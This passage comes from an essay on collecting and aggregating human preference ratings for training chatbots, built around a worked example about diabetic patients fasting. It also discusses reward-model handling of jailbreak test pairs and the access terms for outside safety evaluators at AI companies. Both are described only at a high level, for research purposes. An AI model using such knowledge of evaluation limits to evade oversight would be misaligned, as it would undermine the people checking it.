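| Totals: 35 chose the advice, 15 the plan | 1 of 35 | 6 of 15 | 40–10 |
| One opposing choice, no reason | 4 of 35 | 2 of 15 | 33–17 |
| One opposing choice and its reason | 15 of 35 | 3 of 15 | 23–27 |

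Seeing the totals seems to pull people towards the majority. Of the 15 people who chose the plan and then saw the totals, 6 gave it up, compared with 1 of 15 who saw nothing new. With groups this small, though, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 8% of the time. The effect of the father's story is clearer. It moved 43% of those who read it, while an opposing choice without a reason moved 11%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 to 51 percentage points, so the story had the larger effect, but how much larger is uncertain.

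A manager who judged the exchange by agreement would wrongly conclude that showing raters the totals works better than showing them a reason. Two raters picked at random from a group agree 57% of the time in the first round, 67% after seeing the totals, and only 49% after reading a reason. Stegenga (2014) argues in *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences* that a conference should both consider all the available evidence and bring people's assessments somewhat closer together. Seeing the totals brings raters' assessments closer together but gives them no new evidence about fasting.

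The shift towards the plan isn't necessarily an improvement. The father's story is true and corrects a false assumption about what patients do, but it has no bearing on whether the doses are right. If they are wrong, the exchange has led 15 people to prefer a dangerous reply for a good reason. Three raters moved away from the plan because of the doses, and the developer should act on their doubt first, by asking a pharmacist.

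### What it costs

Suppose a developer pays raters $15 an hour and has five of them label each of 1,000 pairs of replies. If each label takes two minutes and the raters work alone, the labels cost $2,500. Having raters explain each label in a sentence adds a minute per label, or $1,250. If the developer then reopens 300 pairs and each rater spends three minutes on each pair, the second round adds $1,125. The total is $4,875, nearly twice the original cost, not counting platform fees or the time spent checking comments.

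Asking for reasons only on the 300 reopened pairs would bring the total down to $4,000. But raters would know the pair was in dispute when they wrote their reasons, and might defend their labels instead of explaining them. Live discussion is much more expensive. Fifteen minutes on each of the 300 pairs would cost $5,625 on top of the first labels, and five raters would have to be online at the same time.

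Workshops require still more money and, above all, more time. Gao and colleagues paid participants $60 for a preparatory meeting and a two-hour workshop, and $100 if they led a group. The 28 people who then labeled articles on their own received $40 to $190 each, for an average of 15.5 articles. The process took about ten months. The researchers say a small team could have defined the task alone and had a platform finish it in a week.

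The delay may matter more than the cost to a developer on a schedule. The two-round procedure takes at least a few days because the platform has to collect the first ratings before it can distribute the reasons. Some raters won't come back for the second round, and if they are the ones who disliked the opposing comments, the exchange will look more persuasive than it was. The developer should therefore compare the first ratings of people who returned with those of people who didn't, and count a missing second rating as missing, not as a change of mind.

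## Keeping disagreement in the data and the trained model

In the invented exchange about the fasting pair, after the raters read a reason for the opposite choice, 23 preferred the advice not to fast and 27 preferred the plan. The developer now wants to train the chatbot on both rounds of labels and the reasons given for them. A majority vote would reduce these to a single label for the plan, and the chatbot would learn nothing from the 23 raters who disagreed.

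Disagreement can also be lost at stages other than voting. Evaluators may have little to disagree about if the candidate replies are too alike, a reward model can merge their different judgments into a single score, and a developer can leave the disagreement out of the published data.

### Replies too alike to divide raters

Raters can only disagree about the replies they see. If both candidate replies tell the person not to fast, a rater whose father fasts every year can't choose one that supports fasting, and even a very varied pool will produce labels about tone and length instead.

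To find out how often this happens, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared what people want from chatbots with what chatbots offer. The researchers prepared one balanced reply to each of 60 everyday requests, and two that leaned towards opposite values. Most of these contrasts came from the two scales of the World Values Survey, traditional to secular and survival to self-expression. They recruited nationally representative samples, 15,000 people in all, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For 20 of the requests, each person chose among the three replies and an ordinary one from Llama 3.3. The researchers then put the same requests to 21 language models.

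People's choices covered all four combinations of values. The models' English replies fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive combination, which matched only 41% of people's scores. Some of the spread among people is probably due to chance, because each person saw only about seven requests per scale, and someone choosing at random would land off centre about 80% of the time. But all 21 models lean the same way, which chance can't explain.

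Neither drawing more replies from a model nor making its choice of words more random solved the problem. On average, only 15% of sets of four replies included one with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. When the researchers had a model write all four replies together and told it to "represent diverse values", these figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of reply in a set makes another of the same kind less likely.

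The choice of candidates also affected training. Zhang and colleagues used an AI judge in place of raters and tried to steer models towards each of the four values. Models fine-tuned on ordinary candidates, even when these came from 21 different models, beat the originals little more often than chance, while those fine-tuned on the more varied candidates won about 70–90% of the time. However, the same judge picked the preferred replies and scored the results. The experiment shows that training can miss a preference when the candidates are similar, but because each model learned only one value, it doesn't show that one model can serve people who disagree.

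The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English, and raters explained 44% of their choices. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons and only one rater per prompt. The overlap between raters in Community Alignment may be more useful than its size, because a single rating can't show whether the rater was in the majority.

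Candidate replies can differ and still share the assumption that needs testing. *CommunityBench* (2026), a benchmark made from Reddit comments, rejects near-duplicates and requires each set of options to vary in popularity and emotional tone. A warm reply and a stern one could pass both tests even if both assume that the patient can skip the fast. For a factual question, the developer should choose replies that would each be best under a different assumption, as with the advice and the plan.

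### One score for two groups

Suppose the replies do differ. Among the raters, 60% prefer reply A with 95% probability, and the other 40% prefer reply B with 95% probability. The pooled preference for A is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is ln(0.59/0.41), or 0.36. The gap would be the same if everyone were unsure and chose A 59% of the time. Fitting the two groups separately would give gaps of 2.94 in opposite directions.

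If everyone in the pool is mildly unsure, most users will be fine with either reply, but if the pool is split, a large group will strongly dislike whichever reply the chatbot gives. Training treats both cases alike. When β, the weight that keeps the model near its starting point, is 0.1, perfect training would turn even odds between the replies into 38 to 1, so the chatbot would give reply A 97% of the time.

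A majority vote before training exaggerates the gap further. Random panels of five from this pool would choose A 67% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.69 and odds of more than 900 to 1. Larger panels would make the 40% even harder to see.

### An accidental voting rule

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that with more than two replies, the merged scores amount to the result of an election. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. The paper proves that with hidden context, a Bradley–Terry model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each reply by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give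 each reply any score, so real reward models only approximate the result.

A Borda count can reverse a majority. Suppose the developer adds a third reply, the fasting plan without the doses. Sixty percent of the raters rank the advice first, the full plan second and the plan without doses last. The other 40% rank the full plan first, the plan without doses second and the advice last.

| Reply | Wins against advice | Wins against full plan | Wins against plan without doses | Average |
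|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice not to fast | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Full plan | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Plan without doses | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The full plan now gets the highest reward, even though 60% of raters prefer the advice to it. Including a reply that nobody ranked first has changed the winner, so the result depends partly on which candidates the developer generated. The majority could make the advice win again by pretending to prefer the plan without doses to the full plan. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have an incentive to misreport in this way. Doing so also teaches the model a preference the raters don't hold.

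Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to each person. In one of the researchers' examples, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% who could get the grant and annoys everyone else, which counts as minus 1 point each. Including it would bring an average benefit of 1.2 points but lose 80% of comparisons. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also warn that giving extreme preferences their full weight could be dangerous. For medical replies, the developer should ask separately how serious the harm would be if a reply were wrong.

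### What published data leave out

Other people can correct for these effects only if the developer publishes the individual ratings. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined how researchers report human ratings and labels. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 tasks from 1,603 language technology papers published from 2018 to 2025. On a sample that people had also coded, the model matched the coders' agreed answers about as well as two people matched each other.

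The papers described no method of resolving disagreement for 76% of the tasks. Of the 637 tasks with a described method, 53% used a majority vote, 20% had raters discuss items until they agreed, and 2% kept soft labels, which record how the ratings were distributed. Soft labels remained rare, at 0.4% of all tasks before 2022 and 0.6% since.

The 76% includes tasks where researchers averaged the ratings or kept them all, and presumably some where only one person rated each item, so it doesn't measure how often researchers discard disagreement. Readers often can't tell which of these applies, because papers didn't give the number of raters per item for 37% of tasks since 2022, up from 31% before. Papers also reported less about ratings used to test models than about ratings used to build datasets.

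*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers from seven conferences. It describes majority voting as a standard practice that silences minority views, and says that documentation leaves out raters' dissent and the judgment calls they had to make. The review is qualitative, so it is good evidence that these problems are widespread but doesn't measure how often they occur.

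They also criticise treating labels as permanent. In research they cite, image tags that mentioned race or weight became more common during periods of social unrest, and the datasets kept those tags indefinitely. On Longino's account, too, a claim is acceptable to a community at a particular time, so a label should at least have a date.

### Models that keep more than one answer

Researchers proposed most of the alternatives to a single label before 2025. In the 60–40 example, each would keep something different:

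| Method | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | A wins |
| Soft label | 59% for A |
| One output per rater | A prediction for each known rater |
| Jury learning | A verdict that depends on who is on the jury |
| Distributional reward model | A range of scores for each reply |
| Group-wise model | Predictions that can differ between groups |

Soft labels require the least work of these methods. Training on a soft label of 59% gives the same gap of 0.36 as training on every individual vote, so it avoids the exaggeration caused by majority voting. But a soft label still can't distinguish two groups that firmly disagree from one group that is unsure.

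A model with one output per rater can make that distinction. The outputs share most of the network, but each has its own final layer. In 2022, Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that such models could do better on subjective tasks than models trained on majority votes. However, the method needs many ratings from each person, and the model has no output for a user who has never rated anything.

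Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced the same year, also predicts how individual raters would judge an item. The developer specifies a jury, for example six people who have fasted with diabetes and six clinicians, and the system combines the predicted votes of raters who match. Munir and colleagues report that changing the jury altered 14% of decisions about toxic content, and conclude that "truth" depends on who takes part. But most decisions stayed the same, and a changed verdict doesn't show which jury was right. A better reason to use the method is that the developer has to state whose judgments count, so others can object.

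Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a distributional reward model, which gives each reply a range of scores. It can estimate the range from many comparisons. For example, a reply that wins about 60% of the time, whether the other reply is strong or weak, probably divides raters.

They tested it on early Anthropic data in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. They also used pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of pairs. One version of the distributional model did worse, at 32%, when the researchers used its average scores. When they used the low end of each reply's range of scores instead, the rate fell to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Keeping the disagreement therefore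 helped only when the researchers chose a suitable way to use it. On the fasting question, the same cautious rule might favour a bland reply that nobody strongly dislikes, such as "ask your doctor".

Xu and colleagues compared their newer group-wise model, whose sub-networks can specialise in different demographic groups, with a version of jury learning on five datasets. Jury learning was often among the runners-up but did much worse on the largest dataset, which was about toxic posts. The group-wise model did best where raters disagreed a lot and demographics helped predict their ratings. It had little advantage elsewhere, and no method was best on every dataset.

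These studies measured how well a system predicted labels or ranked replies. None trained a chatbot with the system and checked whether the chatbot served users better.

For the fasting question, a simpler solution is to tell the reward model whether the user intends to fast, and have the chatbot ask, because the best reply depends on the user's situation. Asking also avoids having to guess the user's religion and choose a reply based on that guess.

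### Raters who contradict themselves

All these methods assume that a rating reflects a view the rater holds. One way to check this is to show raters the same pair again after they have had time to forget it. About 90% of raters would repeat their choice in the pool with two firm groups, compared with about 52% if everyone were mildly unsure.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at existing data for cases where the same person rated nearly identical material more than once. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where a rater had judged two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated a chatbot's routine answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, 17% of ratings of equivalent prompts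 differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave a request about overriding a reactor's boron controls a score of 100 and a reworded version 0.

The researchers distinguish several causes of disagreement. A rater may have no view, and the developer should then drop the rating or give it less weight. Other raters form a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so the developer needs to ask a better question. The task itself may also be confusing and need fixing. Methods that preserve differences are suitable only for genuine preferences.

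The researchers examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange, and judged that in 25 the rater had no real view. They based this judgment on their own reading of the content. PRISM raters scored several models' replies side by side, so the same plain greeting could reasonably get a high score next to a clumsy reply and a low one next to a better reply.

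Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a lenient bias among inconsistent raters. The gap could also arise because raters who score almost every prompt near 100 have less room to be inconsistent than raters who use the whole scale. If so, the filter may have removed a more lenient point of view along with the noise. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether such filtering improves reward models.

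Asking raters to choose between two replies avoids this problem with the ends of the scale. A developer could repeat one pair in twenty and estimate how often choices change on each topic, without removing anyone. If raters' choices are consistent on grammar but not on religious fasting, the developer should check the fasting questions before blaming the raters.

A rater can be consistent and still understand the task differently from other raters. The psychiatrist who gave nearly every chatbot reply the same score for boundaries appeared to read the rubric differently from a colleague.

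### Tired or distressed raters

A rater's judgment may also depend on how they feel at the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long exposure to distressing material could lead raters to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and reassurance. If raters work under the same conditions, many could shift in the same direction, and averaging their ratings or checking their agreement would not remove the bias.

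The effect could be small in the ratings but grow much larger after training. In one of their examples, strained raters produce 20% of the ratings and are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of reply. This raises the pooled preference for that kind of reply from 50% to 53% and creates a reward gap of 0.12. With β at 0.1, a perfectly optimized model would choose it 77% of the time.

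These numbers are illustrative, and the paper gives no direct evidence that the effect occurs among people who compare chatbot replies. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material for long hours with little support. The hypothesis is still plausible enough to justify a simple check. The developer can randomise the order of items, record how long each person has been working, and repeat some pairs early and late in a shift. If choices drift during the shift, raters should rest and then rejudge the items they judged late in the shift.

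A passing state such as stress isn't a perspective in Longino's sense, because a rater who would take back a judgment the next morning isn't criticising anyone's assumptions. But someone who has spent weeks reading messages from people in crisis may also have learned something about those people, so the developer should ask for a reason before discarding a rating from a stressful job.

### Telling error from difference

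Raters can help explain why their labels differ. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in context, researchers had raters classify their own disagreements as errors, different interpretations of the comment, or "orthogonal" labels, where the raters chose different answers but accepted that both were correct.

Before this step, raters had given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted orthogonal labels as compatible, agreement was at least 72% for every question. Most remaining disagreements came from different interpretations that the raters themselves considered reasonable. Some raters may have accepted a colleague's answer out of politeness, so these figures could overstate how much they agreed. Even so, a low agreement coefficient can make raters look more divided than they are.

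The fasting panel might also be less divided than its votes suggest, if each side accepts that the other's reply is better for some patients. But if one rater still insisted that a doctor's warning is enough to stop most patients from fasting, the disagreement would be about a fact.

Doing the quicker check first saves work. Repeating a few pairs takes little time and shows how much of the disagreement is noise. Asking raters whether they accept each other's labels takes longer, so the developer can save it for disagreements that noise doesn't explain. Only the disputes that remain after both checks need a pharmacist or new evidence.

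### Keeping disagreement in order to examine it

Perspectivism is an approach to data that treats raters' different points of view as information to preserve. On the strong version of this view, every label is valid for the person who gave it, so disagreements between raters don't need to be resolved. Munir and colleagues come close to the strong version when they call for data work to stop looking for a single right answer and start "mapping the diversity of human experience".

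Social objectivity also requires a developer to keep disagreement, but for a different reason. People can't criticise an assumption if a majority vote has removed the only evidence that someone doubted it. Once the disagreement is visible, criticism may show that one side was wrong, and then the developer should stop training on the mistaken labels. Longino calls this response to criticism uptake, and she doesn't require a community to keep a belief merely because somebody once held it.

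The two approaches differ on what to do when raters disagree about whether the doses in the fasting plan are safe. Under strong perspectivism, a developer might train a model to give each answer as often as the raters did, or to predict which answer a particular user would give. But whether a dose is safe doesn't depend on what the patient believes, so the developer should find out which answer is right and train on it.

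Perspectivism is easier to defend when ratings are meant to record a community's views or people's tastes. If half of a group finds a joke offensive, the developer can report the split without waiting for one half to persuade the other. The weaker version of perspectivism, under which developers need only publish individual labels, is good advice for factual questions too.

Munir and colleagues don't apply the strong version consistently, which improves their review. They recommend that raters discuss conflicting labels and that developers consider the reasons behind them. They also cite a study in which people with direct experience labelled more accurately than paid crowdworkers, which is possible only if some labels are wrong.

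Like Longino, Fazelpour and Fleisher don't think every difference deserves protection. They also note that a user who never learns of a dispute may trust the system too much, which is a reason for developers to document disagreements they couldn't settle.

A developer that lets criticism end a disagreement may declare it over too soon, because the developer has a deadline and pays the people who are objecting. It should therefore keep the original labels even after it stops training on them, along with the date, the objection and the evidence used to answer it. If new evidence turns up, someone can reopen the question without having to find the dissenting raters again.

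Some well-supported disagreements will remain after discussion. The clinicians who trust the international risk tool and those who side with the Arab Diabetes Forum have heard each other's arguments, and the patient data don't clearly favour either side. The developer shouldn't settle their dispute by counting how many of each it hired. Its chatbot can explain that specialists disagree about who can fast safely, and state firmly what both sides accept, including when to break the fast.

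### What to do with each kind of disagreement

| Kind of disagreement | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The rater withdraws the label on a second look | Correct it and keep the original on file |
| No settled view | The rater's choice changes when the same pair comes back | Drop the rating or give it less weight |
| Passing state | Choices drift with hours worked or after distressing items | Have the rater judge the item again after a rest |
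| Different readings of the task | Each rater is consistent, but their reasons rely on different criteria | Ask about each criterion separately |
| Compatible answers | Each rater accepts the other's label under a stated condition | Put the condition in the reward model's input, or have the chatbot ask the user |
| Dispute about a fact | New evidence could change someone's mind | Check the evidence, then train on one answer if it settles the matter |
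| Well-supported difference | Both sides have answered the other's strongest criticism | Keep both with their reasons, and have the chatbot explain them |
| Taste or a community's views | No further fact would change the rating | Keep the proportions and, where possible, let users choose |
| Conflict over policy | People agree on the facts but not on what the chatbot should do | Let whoever has the authority decide, and record the dissent |

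A disagreement can belong in more than one row, and sometimes the developer won't know where it belongs. The safest default is to keep the individual labels and mark the question as open. If the chatbot has to answer before anyone can settle it, the developer should compare what would happen if each side were wrong. For example, a patient who is told to see a pharmacist unnecessarily wastes an afternoon, but one who follows a plan with the wrong dose could end up in hospital.

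## Letting criticism change the rating guidelines

Some disagreements come from the guidelines themselves. Suppose one rule is "for medical questions, prefer the more cautious reply". Under this rule, the man whose father fasts every year has to choose the advice not to fast, whatever he knows about patients. Discussing the item with other raters won't help him, so somebody has to change the rule.

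Letting criticism change the rating guidelines requires two of Longino's four conditions, public standards that critics can challenge and uptake of their criticism. Rating pools seem worse equipped to meet these than the other two. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters seldom have a channel for questioning the labels they apply. The lack of a channel reinforces the idea that whoever pays for the project decides what the labels mean.

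### Standards people can point to

Public standards and uptake depend on each other. Rolin explains that a community uses its shared standards to decide which criticism deserves uptake and what would count as a satisfactory answer. But the standards also shut out critics who don't follow them, so a community that requires many shared standards will hear fewer perspectives. Rolin leaves open how many a community needs.

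A rating pool can probably manage with very few requirements for objections. It could ask objectors only to name the rule or item they think is at fault and say what might go wrong for a user, which a patient can do without knowing any clinical terms.

Some companies already publish broader standards for their models. In May 2024, OpenAI released a first draft of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It said in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that it wanted people to be able to discuss the choices involved. In the later *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it called the Spec a public reference point that people can critique, with a process for changing individual parts.

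Raters usually work from guidelines that are more detailed than the Spec, so publishing the Spec helps them only if each rule in the guidelines cites the part of the Spec it applies. A rater could then object that the rule about caution misreads the Spec, or that the Spec itself is wrong. The person who edits the guidelines can deal with the first objection but probably can't change the Spec.

### From an objection to new labels

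A working route for criticism could look like this:

1. Raters can object to any item or rule from the screen where they work, and the developer pays for the time it takes.
2. A named person with the power to change the guidelines answers within ten working days.
3. The answer and the reason for it go into an uptake log, which everyone in the pool can read.
4. If a rule changes, the log gives the date, both wordings and the objection that prompted the change.
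5. The developer finds the labels that the old rule may have affected and has raters judge those items again.

The last step is easy to neglect because the guidelines already look corrected, but the reward model will keep learning from the old labels until someone replaces them.

Suppose the man objects on 3 March that the rule about caution assumes patients will do as they are told. The guidelines editor agrees and changes the rule on 10 March to "prefer the reply that would leave this person safest, given what they are likely to do". The developer has 1,200 older items in which a user might ignore medical advice. Having five raters rejudge them all would cost $3,000, at $15 an hour and two minutes per label, so the developer starts with 120.

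New panels judge 60 of these items under the old rule and another 60 under the new one. The majority label changes on 5 items under the old rule and 20 under the new one. The 5 changes are a baseline for how often a new panel disagrees with an old one when the rule stays the same. The difference of 15 in 60 suggests that the new rule changes about a quarter of the labels, with a 95% interval from 11% to 39%, so the developer should pay to re-rate the rest.

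The editor may reject an objection but should log a reason that the objector can dispute. The objector should get one appeal to somebody outside the guidelines team.

### Routes that only look open

A developer can set up all of this and still ignore its critics. Counting objections, answers and changes to the guidelines is enough to find the most obvious cases. If raters sent 200 objections in three months and the editor answered 15, the process for handling criticism isn't working. Even if the editor answered all 200, changing nothing would mean that either every critic was wrong or the answers were a formality.

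Counting changes isn't enough, though, because an editor can accept trivial objections and refuse the awkward ones. To test for this, the developer can ask outside reviewers to judge which objections were sound, without telling them which ones the editor accepted. The figures below are invented.

| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Objections | 200 | 200 |
| Answered within ten days | 180 | 196 |
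| Led to a change | 30 | 30 |
| Changes from the 50 objections that reviewers found sound | 26 (52%) | 8 (16%) |
| Changes from the other 150 | 4 (3%) | 22 (15%) |

Pool B answers more objections on time and makes as many changes, but sound objections there are hardly more likely than unsound ones to change the guidelines. The reviewers need to include people from outside the company's usual circle, or they may reject the same objections for the same bad reasons.

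An almost empty log is harder to interpret. Five hundred raters who send four objections in three months may be satisfied with the guidelines, or they may think objecting is pointless or risky. The developer could have a pharmacist write ten faults into a set of practice guidelines, tell raters that it wants criticism, and see how many faults they report. If they report eight of the ten but almost never object to the real guidelines, they can evidently spot faults, and the developer should find out what is stopping them from objecting.

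### What public input has changed

Companies have also asked the public about their models' rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, the document of principles Anthropic uses in training. Participants proposed 1,127 statements on the online platform Polis and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers kept statements with broad support across the two opinion groups that emerged. The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half.

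*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that an experimental model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic then added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

That is a small but real change, and its origin can be traced. The method also suits polling better than criticism. Participants could vote on a statement but not reply to it, and a rule that keeps only what both groups support will tend to drop an objection that few people have thought of.

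In 2025, OpenAI collected judgments from about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English (*Collective alignment*, 2025). For each of 5 to 20 prompts, participants ranked four replies, explained their choices and wrote their own criteria, but they didn't comment on the Model Spec itself. Three of the four replies were meant to represent different opinions about the best answer.

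A model then ranked the same replies by applying the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate how well the Spec itself matches people's preferences, because the model had already been trained on human preference data, which OpenAI says probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

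The researchers turned these gaps into proposed edits in two ways. In one, a model suggested edits and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher suggested edits after reading the responses, and a model checked them against people's explanations. The researcher picked up subtler points, for example that people would want the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but this approach is hard to scale.

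OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, either on principle or because they were impractical. Some proposals clarified wording that could be misread, while others would have changed a principle. OpenAI says that changes to higher-ranking rules in the Spec are less likely to succeed. Its reviewers also considered risks that the participants' answers couldn't reveal, such as mass manipulation under a more permissive rule.

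That can be a good reason to reject a proposal. But OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with the participants, so nobody knows whether it understood them or whether its reasons would have satisfied them. An easy improvement would have been to send each proposal back to the people whose answers inspired it, with a sentence explaining the decision. OpenAI lists this kind of exercise among the feedback mechanisms it is investing in, so it may be able to add this step in the future.

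Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. Its staff wrote it, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. The new version explains its rules, which gives critics more to argue with than a bare list would. But readers can't tell from the finished text whose criticism changed it. They would need the comments, Anthropic's answers and the earlier drafts.

### Critics from outside the company

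Better internal routes for criticism still leave in place the assumptions that everyone involved shares. Longino's remedy is criticism from other communities. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began giving outside evaluators more access. These evaluators mostly study dangerous model behaviour, not rating guidelines, but the terms of their access show how much a company will let a critic see and publish.

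In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic argued that it can't make all its safety information public, so evaluators should examine the information and publish their conclusions. Dmytro Syzov (2026) describes more of the terms of this access in a Ukrainian article for InternetUA.

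OpenAI followed with four organisations, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce set out its conditions in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts, for six weeks |
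| Limits on publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected the conclusions |

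METR's first major report after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows why the right to discuss redactions matters. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, it had the right to redact anything non-public, which is broader than the categories in the table. METR could at least tell readers about the redactions and Anthropic's right to make them. Readers know that an outside critic has examined the evidence, but they can't examine most of it themselves.

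The arrangement at OpenAI is more limited. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of that promise. Critics made a similar point in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx also complained that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and said that talking to employees helps evaluators "find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

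Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its working conditions publicly an essential part of the agreement. Apollo had already argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model misses problems that arise earlier, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. The same is true of ratings. Someone who tests the finished chatbot may find that it tells everyone not to fast, but would have to see the guidelines to discover the rule about caution.

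These evaluators work outside the companies but in the same research field, and they may share many of its assumptions. OpenAI must also approve Transluce's staff, though its stated grounds are security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. For the fasting guidelines, the developer would need critics from outside the field, such as a diabetes clinic and a patients' group. They should be able to read the guidelines and the uptake log, and publish their findings without a veto. Transluce's promise to publish the requests that OpenAI refused is particularly worth copying.

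### Does the theory presuppose liberalism?

Sample (2023), in *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge*, argues that Longino's conditions for knowledge aren't neutral because they rest on a liberal ideal of society, close to Mill's, in which power is spread out and everyone has a voice. Longino says the conditions make criticism "effective", but Sample finds no standard of effectiveness in Longino's work apart from the kind of discussion Longino already favours. Persuading someone who doesn't share the ideal would take a political argument, and Longino's main books offer mostly epistemological ones.

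Sample is right that deciding who counts as a critic gives some people authority and takes it from others. His examples include people who promoted hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 and resented institutions' preference for randomised trials. Designers who give trial data more weight than anecdotes in an evaluator pool are making the same choice and should say so.

But for factual questions, such as whether a dose is wrong, a developer can defend the conditions by their results, without relying on liberal values. It could have one team revise a set of guidelines using a log of raters' objections and another revise the same guidelines without it, then ask pharmacists which version leads to fewer dangerous labels. If the log made no difference, that would count against using it, even if it seemed fair.

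This defence doesn't cover policy questions, such as how much risk a chatbot should help an adult take. A developer that lets the public or its raters influence the answers needs political reasons for doing so. Sample asks philosophers to consider whom they represent and how those people can hold the philosophers to account. A developer could answer both questions about itself at the top of its guidelines.

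### Critics who can lose their jobs

Raters may be formally entitled to criticise the guidelines but unable to do so in practice. Smart and colleagues describe much of the industry as precarious piecework, often at poverty wages, with few permanent jobs and little chance to form a union. A rater who depends on next week's tasks has good reason not to tell the client that its rule is foolish.

The platform can easily protect raters by passing on their objections without names, and the contract can forbid anyone to drop a rater for objecting. The developer should also check whether objectors keep getting work. If 75% of the raters who objected in March get tasks in April (60 of 80), compared with 90% of those who didn't object (1,080 of 1,200), the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But some objectors may have left because they were fed up, so someone outside the company should ask them why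 they stopped before concluding that the company punished them.

These measures do not make raters the company's equals, because it can still end the whole contract. Raters would gain more standing from an organisation that could bargain over terms than from an objection button, and an outside body could keep a copy of the log. The objection about unequal power is strong, and it applies to most workplaces, including universities. It gives the developer a reason to protect critics and not to take silence as agreement. But even timid raters will sometimes report that a rule is wrong, and the developer can act on that.

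### Flooding the venue

An open venue can also attract people who want to overwhelm it. Suppose a campaign group sends 5,000 objections to the fasting rule. At five minutes each, one person would need more than ten weeks of full-time work to answer them, and the pharmacist's note about a wrong dose might go unread.

The editor should answer each distinct argument once. If the 5,000 messages contain a dozen distinct arguments, the editor can publish a dozen answers, since the number of people who sent an argument is irrelevant to whether it is right. AI tools make it easy to word the same complaint in thousands of ways, so the developer should group messages by the rule they criticize and the harm they allege. It should also read a random sample of the grouped messages to check for new points it missed. Raters and invited critics can have a separate queue with a limit on open objections per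 person.

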